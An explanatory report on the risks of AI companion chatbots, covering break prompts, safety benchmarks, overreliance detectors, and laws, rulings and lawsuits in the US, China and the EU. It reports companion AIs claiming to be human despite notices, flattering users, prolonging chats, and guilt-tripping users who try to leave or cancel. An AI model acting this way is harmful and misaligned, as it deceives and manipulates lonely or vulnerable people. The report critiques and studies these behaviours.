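Reminding users that a chatbot isn't human could also harm them. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises an opinion paper in which Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that an isolated person may feel more alone when told that their one source of support isn't human. People also confide in chatbots partly because they aren't human, so a reminder might encourage the disclosures that deepen attachment. In Higley's (2026) interview, *Ask the expert*, Campos-Castillo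 calls for research on the wording and timing of reminders. Neither harm has experimental support yet, but the argument is a good reason to test reminders on lonely users before relying on them.

People who are confused about whether a companion is human need to be told that it is an AI more than other users do. Thongbue Wongbandue's conversation with "Big sis Billie" displayed an AI notice, but the character repeatedly contradicted it. For someone like him, an honest answer from the character about being an AI would probably matter more than a banner.

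OpenAI has added break prompts to ChatGPT for exceptionally long conversations, according to Madhyamam Online's *OpenAI adds “take-a-break” prompts to ChatGPT, aims to curb emotional over-reliance*. No published trial appears to have tested such prompts in a chatbot, and the closest evidence concerns phone apps. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites a six-week experiment with 280 people in which a short wait before an app opened, with the option to turn back, cut openings by 57%. It also cites a study in which smartwatch prompts reduced screen time at first, but the reduction shrank over two weeks.

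Break prompts interrupt a conversation, perhaps when someone is upset, unlike a wait before opening an app, which interrupts a habit. Added effort can also simply annoy people. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) tested six ways of slowing each exchange, such as making people hold down four keys to read a reply. All six increased workload for the 24 participants, who were doing writing tasks. Chen and Gero had already rejected longer delays because these risked feeling punitive.

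### What a single-turn test misses

Researchers use benchmarks, standard sets of prompts with rules for scoring the replies, to check how models handle emotional conversations. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tested four models, which are now old, on 368 prompts and found that replies reinforcing companionship were much more common than replies setting boundaries.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 969 opening messages taken or adapted from real ChatGPT conversations, checking for behaviour such as flattery, claims to have feelings and attempts to prolong the chat. Grok-4.7 failed 13.8% of the checks, compared with 67.3% for Grok-3, released 19 months earlier, so developers can evidently improve this behaviour quickly. GPT-6-Astra failed 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6%. These are not failure rates for ordinary use, because the researchers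 chose messages and checks that older models had failed.

Honesty about being an AI improved least in the newest releases. In 63% of the relevant checks, averaged across all 26 models, the model did not disclose that it was an AI to a user who seemed to treat it as a person.

A good opening reply is weak evidence about the rest of a conversation. *CompanionSafe* (2026) tested ten role-play models in conversations of up to seven turns. Of the seven-turn conversations that became unsafe, only 16% did so at the first reply and 44% after the third turn. Longer conversations give a model more chances to fail, both in tests and in real use. The 17 chatbots in the suicide study would also have scored almost equally on a test that stopped at the first reply. When Huang and colleagues added 229 longer conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from fifth place to eleventh.

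Newer benchmarks test models over several turns of conversation. *CoMPASS* (2026) measures how models reinforce one-sided bonds. *CompanionBench* (2026) tries to distinguish good companionship from warmth alone, since a good companion must know when to challenge someone as well as when to affirm them.

Many benchmarks test models without the persona, memory and instructions that an app adds. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) compared products under identical crisis conditions. Companion apps and Grok 4.3 formed the most harmful group, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had much lower rates of harmful behaviour. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested the Replika app by giving simulated users paid accounts with a boyfriend or girlfriend character. Tests with simulated users can show how a companion behaves,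 but not how it would affect a real person.

### Detecting overreliance in conversations

In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published a classification of 14 signs of emotional overreliance and 35 kinds of harm. The signs include letting the chatbot judge one's feelings, calling it irreplaceable and becoming distressed when it changes. The harms affect the individual, a particular relationship or a wider social circle. Three to five people labelled each of the 114 donated conversations. Signs of overreliance appeared in 9.8% of users' messages, and five conversations contained 61% of those messages.

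The researchers then used three open language models to build yes-or-no detectors for each sign. They judged the detectors mainly by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a detector finds most real cases and most of the cases it flags are real. For 12 of the 14 signs, at least one detector reached their minimum score of 0.70. Every detector missed all examples of the other two signs, no longer needing to talk to other people and returning compulsively after trying to stop. The data contained only six examples of these, but they are arguably the most important signs because they concern loss of human contact and loss of control.

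The successful scores are probably too high, because they come from the best of many versions and the detectors could read up to five messages after the one they were judging. A live system would have to wait for those messages.

The test sets also contained one real example for every four others, but the signs are much rarer in practice. The best detector for emotional dependence found 77.5% of real examples, and 79.3% of its alarms were correct, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 5% of other messages. In the full data, only 1.4% of messages showed dependence, or 14 in every 1,000. The detector would find about 11 of those 14 and raise about 50 false alarms, so only about 18% of its alarms would be correct. The real figure could be higher, because the researchers deliberately made half of the negative examples difficult.

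### False alarms, privacy and sales

The same problem affects a detector for users in crisis. In the earlier example, 1% of users were in crisis, and the detector caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else, so only about 15% of the people it flagged in a single check were in crisis. If the app checked everyone weekly for a year and the detector's errors were independent, it would wrongly flag 93% of the users who were never in crisis at least once (1 − 0.95^52). In practice, it would probably keep flagging the same people, such as those who make bleak jokes or write violent fiction.

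Nguyen and colleagues argue that more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence, and that automated detection alone should never justify a drastic response. If someone repeatedly defers to the companion, it might ask what they think before giving advice. If they start to treat it as a replacement for people, it might mention other sources of support. The researchers did not test these responses.

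Even gentle responses require software to analyse intimate conversations continually, including what users write about partners and relatives who never agreed to it. Nguyen and colleagues warn that companies could reuse the results of this analysis to increase engagement. A user who calls a companion irreplaceable would probably find it hard to cancel, so a company could use the same flag to decide when to raise the price. Jiang and colleagues' experiment suggests that many models would exploit such information if instructed to. A company that uses a detector should therefore keep its results away from marketing and training, and delete them once they are no longer needed.

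### Safer defaults and the choice of a warm companion

Safeguards that have little downside for most users, such as neutral farewells and honest answers about being an AI, can apply to everyone. This avoids the need to detect who is vulnerable and protects people a detector would miss. Help in a crisis has to be targeted, but it can respond to what someone has just written without building a profile of them. Adults can also choose protections for themselves. For example, someone with bipolar disorder could, while well, set a spending limit that takes several days to lift.

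Warmth is a harder case because many adults want it. TechRadar headlined an interview with a therapist *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’*. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, a caring companion relieved loneliness more than an unemotional assistant did, and Kirk and colleagues found no average harm to emotional health from a month of warm conversation. People with few other sources of comfort would lose most if companies removed that warmth. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that any definition of overreliance contains assumptions about how people ought to seek support.

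A cooler default could still be reasonable if adults can change it, since people in Kirk and colleagues' trial grew to like the cooler chatbots. Huang and colleagues treat their own rules as defaults that an informed adult may override, for example by asking for role-play.

To choose between a warm AI companion and a cooler one, people need to know that a warmer companion can be more likely to agree with them and less accurate. The screen where they choose should include a warning about this unless the developer can show that the warm companion is as accurate as the cooler one.

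## What the law does for vulnerable adults

In most places, the law does not require companies to give adults the safeguards that researchers recommend. New York, for example, requires companies to tell users that their companion is software and to refer them to a crisis line if they mention suicide, but the same law does not stop companies from designing companions that plead with users not to leave.

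Laws can require companies to disclose that a chatbot is AI, follow a procedure in a crisis, avoid manipulative designs or protect personal data. Courts can also hold companies liable for defective products or deceptive marketing.

The table compares the main laws. Its US rows are based on the enacted texts of the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (SB 243, 2025), the New York State Legislature's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) and the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (SB 5, 2026).

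| Law | What it gives adults | What someone must prove | Who enforces it | In force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | AI notice if the chatbot could pass for human; crisis procedure | A breach that injured the person suing | Injured users | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York's companion law | AI notice for every user; crisis procedure | A missing notice or procedure | Attorney General | Yes, since November 2025 |
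| Connecticut, SB 5 (companion sections) | As in California, plus measures against claiming to be human | A missing notice, procedure or measure | Attorney General | No, from January 2027 |
| China's rules on human-like AI | AI notice, crisis help, and limits on dependence, manipulation and obstructed exits | A breach, and perhaps damaged relationships | Internet regulator and other agencies | Yes, since July 2026 |
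| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Ban on some manipulation and exploitation | Distorted behaviour and actual or likely significant harm | National authorities | Yes, since February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI notice unless it is obvious | A missing notice | National authorities | Yes, since August 2026 |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Limits on the use of personal data | Unlawful or unclear use of data | Data protection authorities; individuals can also sue | Yes, since 2018 |

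### AI notices and crisis procedures

California's law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across conversations. This could include ChatGPT, even if OpenAI markets it for other purposes. New York's law covers only chatbots that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. It excludes products designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, so OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is exempt. Several of the features in New York's definition help companions build attachment, but the law does not restrict any of them.

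New York requires a notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and every three hours if the interaction continues. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment suggests that a plain notice like this probably won't make a companion less persuasive.

A companion character can also contradict its notice, as "Big sis Billie" did. In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips reports that characters on Character.AI, Nastia and Kindroid claimed to be human when Phillips asked them in November 2026. From January 2027, Connecticut's law requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to be human or contradicting its own notice.

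All three states require companies to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If a user expresses a risk again after a referral, Connecticut's law also requires the next referral to follow "clinical best practices". This is a sensible duty, though nobody yet knows which approach works best for chatbots. Starting in July 2027, California requires companies to report how many referrals they made each year, but these reports will not show whether anyone received help.

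### Dependence, older people and leaving a conversation

Connecticut's law is unusually specific about manipulative tactics. Companies must take measures to stop companions from simulating loneliness or guilt when a user wants to leave, discouraging breaks, or implying that a purchase is necessary to keep the relationship. These rules protect only users under 18, so they would not cover Margaret, the invented 70-year-old widow whose companion said it would be "all alone" without her. They might not protect 14-year-old Leo either, because he gave a false age, and a company has a defence if it had reason to believe the user was an adult.

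Another part of the same act does help adults. Since October 2026, it has required anyone selling an AI subscription to disclose whether they can limit or remove features. Such a notice could have warned Replika's subscribers in 2023 that the company might change their companions, though it would not have prevented the change.

China's rules go much further for adults. They apply to services that imitate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises the rules, and シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) gives a full Japanese translation.

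Article 19 requires the company to stop the service promptly when a user asks to exit by a button, a voice command or a keyword, and bars it from obstructing the exit by continuing the interaction. Margaret's companion would probably break this rule if the system treated "goodnight" as a request to exit. Users also get a reminder after every two hours of continuous use.

Article 10 of China's AI companion rules bars companies from aiming to replace social contact or induce addiction. Article 8 bans excessive flattery and inducing emotional dependence, but its scope is unclear. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026) reproduces the Chinese wording, which includes damage to the user's real relationships in the same clause, so a regulator may have to prove that damage too. This would be difficult from chat records alone. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) reads the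 clause more broadly, so that either dependence or damaged relationships would be enough.

Article 15 requires companies to give older users guidance, prominent risk warnings and prompt answers to requests for help. It doesn't restrict which companions older users may have. The draft published in December 2025 would have stopped companies from simulating an older user's relatives, but the final text omits that ban, so a widow can still choose a companion modelled on her husband.

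The special protections depend on age, so a depressed 40-year-old gets only the general ones. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) propose adding mental condition as a ground for protection. Companies would then have to learn or infer users' diagnoses, which would lead to errors and reduce users' privacy.

China's rules cap fines at 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, even when a breach harms someone's life or health. For a large company, an order to suspend the service is a far more serious threat.

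### Article 5 applied to a guilt-inducing farewell

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act contains two bans that could apply to AI companions. A company that breaks either can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

| Element | Manipulation, Article 5(1)(a) | Exploiting vulnerability, Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| **Method** | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
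| **Effect on behaviour** | Material distortion that appreciably impairs an informed decision and leads to a different one | Material distortion |
| **Harm** | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |

Suppose that Margaret lives in Ireland and her companion answers every "goodnight" with its message about being all alone.

The message exerts emotional pressure through a false claim, since the software will not be lonely. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on Article 5 weaken a company's possible defence that the technique was not purposeful because nobody wrote the line. They recognise that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback, as the chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues did.

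Under the guidelines, loneliness does not qualify as a vulnerability for the second ban because anyone can experience it. Temporary unemployment and heavy debt do qualify, as specific social or economic situations. The guidelines add that the first ban may still cover the exploitation of loneliness. They don't bind courts, but national authorities will probably follow them.

Margaret's age could qualify if the message exploited a weakness connected with it, such as declining cognition, but being 70 would not be enough by itself. A lonely 45-year-old would have to rely on the first ban unless they had a disability, which the Act treats as a long-term impairment. Chronic depression might count as a disability, but a few weeks of grief probably would not.

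An authority would then have to show that the message materially distorted Margaret's behaviour. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, a pleading message delayed people by about half a minute, which is weak evidence that it appreciably impaired anyone's ability to decide.

Significant harm is the hardest element to prove. One guilt-inducing farewell is almost certainly lawful under Article 5, because half a minute of lost sleep is not significant harm. But the Act recognises harm that accumulates, so a nightly pattern might be unlawful if evidence showed that Margaret stayed up for hours most nights and became ill, or spent money she needed. The best evidence would be the company's own records, which outsiders rarely see.

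EU consumer law may suit some cases better. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, it is aggressive for a trader to influence a customer's decision by exploiting a serious misfortune that the trader knows about. In the earlier invented example, Ruth's companion used her father's death to argue against cancelling her subscription. The company had stored the bereavement in its notes, although it might dispute that a database note amounts to knowledge. National consumer authorities can enforce this directive now, and they would not have to prove significant harm.

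Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Act's preamble asks providers to consider people who are vulnerable because of age or disability if the system is also intended for them. Disclosure could help someone with dementia, but it wouldn't reduce Margaret's attachment.

The planned Digital Fairness Act could fill some of the gap. The European Commission intends it to tackle dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation, and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments must agree on any proposal before it becomes law, so the act is not in force as of December 2026.

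### Italy's fine against Replika's maker

Data protection law applies to adults whether or not they are vulnerable. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million in 2025. The authority objected to Luka's legal basis for using people's data, its explanations of that use and its failure to check ages properly. The fine was a regulator's decision, so it carries more weight than an allegation, but the authority did not find that Replika made adults dependent.

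Mills also describes a complaint that three organisations sent to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in January 2025, accusing Luka of deceptive marketing and manipulative sales tactics. Such a complaint is only a request for the FTC to act. Separately, in September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information about companion chatbots, with a focus on children. Just Security reports that nearly a year later these orders had led to no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

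### The Garcia ruling and its settlement

Product liability law lets an injured person sue over a defective product even if no statute mentions chatbots. The claimant generally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Companies have argued that a chatbot's words are not a product and that free-speech law protects those words.

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the Middle District of Florida allowed most of Megan Garcia's claims against Character.AI and Google to proceed (No. 6:24-cv-1903). She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

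The ruling's reasoning about products didn't depend on the age of Garcia's son, so an injured adult could use the same argument. The ruling did not find that the chatbot caused the son's death, because when a company asks a judge to dismiss a case, the judge assumes the allegations are true and decides whether they could support a claim.

The companies settled with Garcia and other families in January 2026, so no jury tested the allegations. Mills counts five settled cases. A settlement isn't an admission of liability and sets no precedent. Other judges can follow Conway's ruling, but they don't have to.

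A new Product Liability Directive will give adults in the EU a clearer route to compensation for harm from products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product and covers medically confirmed damage to psychological health. Distress alone would not be enough, and the claimant would still have to link the damage to a defect.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

A right to sue is worth less if the company cannot pay. Character.AI's maker filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, in case 26-11603. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a filing in which the company blames the bankruptcy on high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

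Character.AI told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it hoped to find a buyer who would keep the platform running, and would otherwise close it. The company had already agreed to sell some assets to Disney, according to KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* (2026).

A bankruptcy filing normally pauses private lawsuits for money, and people with unproven injury claims must compete with other creditors for the company's remaining assets. State enforcement suits can often continue, though a state may be unable to collect a penalty. Phillips warns that the company's records of intimate conversations could also be sold or licensed. Users could then lose their companions while someone else acquires what they confided. Chinese law gives companion users the right to copy and delete their chat records, which would be useful in this situation.

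### The 2026 state lawsuits against OpenAI

State attorneys general can bring cases that individual users would struggle to win. Under many consumer protection laws, a state can sue over deceptive marketing without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death or illness.

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safer than it was. The alleged harms include reinforced delusions, encouragement of self-harm and unhealthy emotional dependence. Arizona also alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to simulate compassion and encourage long conversations. OpenAI points to its safeguards and says it continues to strengthen them.

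Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects other plaintiffs to copy that case. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. Phillips compares California's suit with Kentucky's case against Character.AI, in which the state accuses the company of subjecting residents to an "uncontrolled experiment".

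All of these remain allegations. They matter for adults because consumer protection law covers adults as well as minors, and because they concern a general-purpose assistant, which is what most people who seek company from AI use. If a state won only on deceptive marketing, though, OpenAI might be able to comply by changing its safety claims without changing how warm ChatGPT is.

### The free-speech objection

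Novelists can invent a lover who begs the heroine not to go, so it is hard to explain why a state could forbid a chatbot character from doing the same. Under the First Amendment, US courts usually strike down restrictions based on the content of speech unless the restriction is narrowly designed to serve a compelling purpose. A law extending Connecticut's list to adults would face this test, and protecting adults from words they may want to read is a weaker justification than protecting children. Conway also allowed Character.AI to invoke its users' right to receive speech, so the argument involves users' interests as well as the company's.

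Supporters of regulation can reply that a novel doesn't respond when the reader tries to close it. A law could also regulate what the software does without restricting what the character says. For instance, it could require an exit command that always works and a subscription that users can cancel without talking to the companion. False claims made to sell a product receive little protection, so a state could probably punish a companion company whose character posed as a human to sell an upgrade. These rules would leave possessive characters available to adults who enjoy them.

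### Autonomy and emergency contacts

*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) contrasts two views of the user. The laws of New York and California let adults decide how close they get to a companion and intervene mainly when there is a danger of suicide or self-harm. China's approach treats people in these relationships as vulnerable and regulates the relationship itself. The American view respects choice, but it assumes that the product isn't undermining that choice. A rule against obstructing users who try to leave fits either view, because it helps people do what they have already decided to do.

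China's crisis rule is harder to defend on grounds of autonomy. Companies must collect an emergency contact or similar details, and must notify a guardian or that contact if a user clearly shows a risk of suicide or faces a major financial loss. This could save someone's life, but it could also expose an adult to an abusive relative, or lead people who confide only in their AI companion to hide suicidal thoughts from it. A company that relied on an automated detector alone would probably alarm many families needlessly. Asking users in advance whom to contact, and for which emergencies, would better respect their wishes.

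### The innovation objection

Critics of broad rules can point to China, where Doubao and Qwen, the country's two largest consumer AI apps, shut down user-made characters when the rules took effect. In National Business Daily's *AI拟人化新规正式落地* (2026), Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, attributes the closures to compliance costs and uncertainty about what counts as emotional interaction. Xue says some companies preferred to withdraw a feature rather than risk breaking the rules.

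Huang Wenhong of a Chinese government research institute argues in Science and Technology Daily's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026) that the rules are guardrails rather than a brake. Huang expects higher costs at first, then better products for uses such as company for older people. Huang may be right, but later improvements did not help users who lost a companion in July. Just Security reports that some of them, given about ten days' notice, were mourning characters modelled on dead relatives. The rules require advance notice where possible, but they set no minimum period and do not require companies to help people move their companions elsewhere.

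Smaller apps kept running, so some users may have moved to services with fewer resources for safety. Vague wording is a problem in the US too. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* notes that Connecticut does not fully define "inappropriate emotional dependence". A company can far more easily check whether its exit button works than whether a user's dependence has become inappropriate, and it is less likely to shut down a whole service to comply with a rule it can test.
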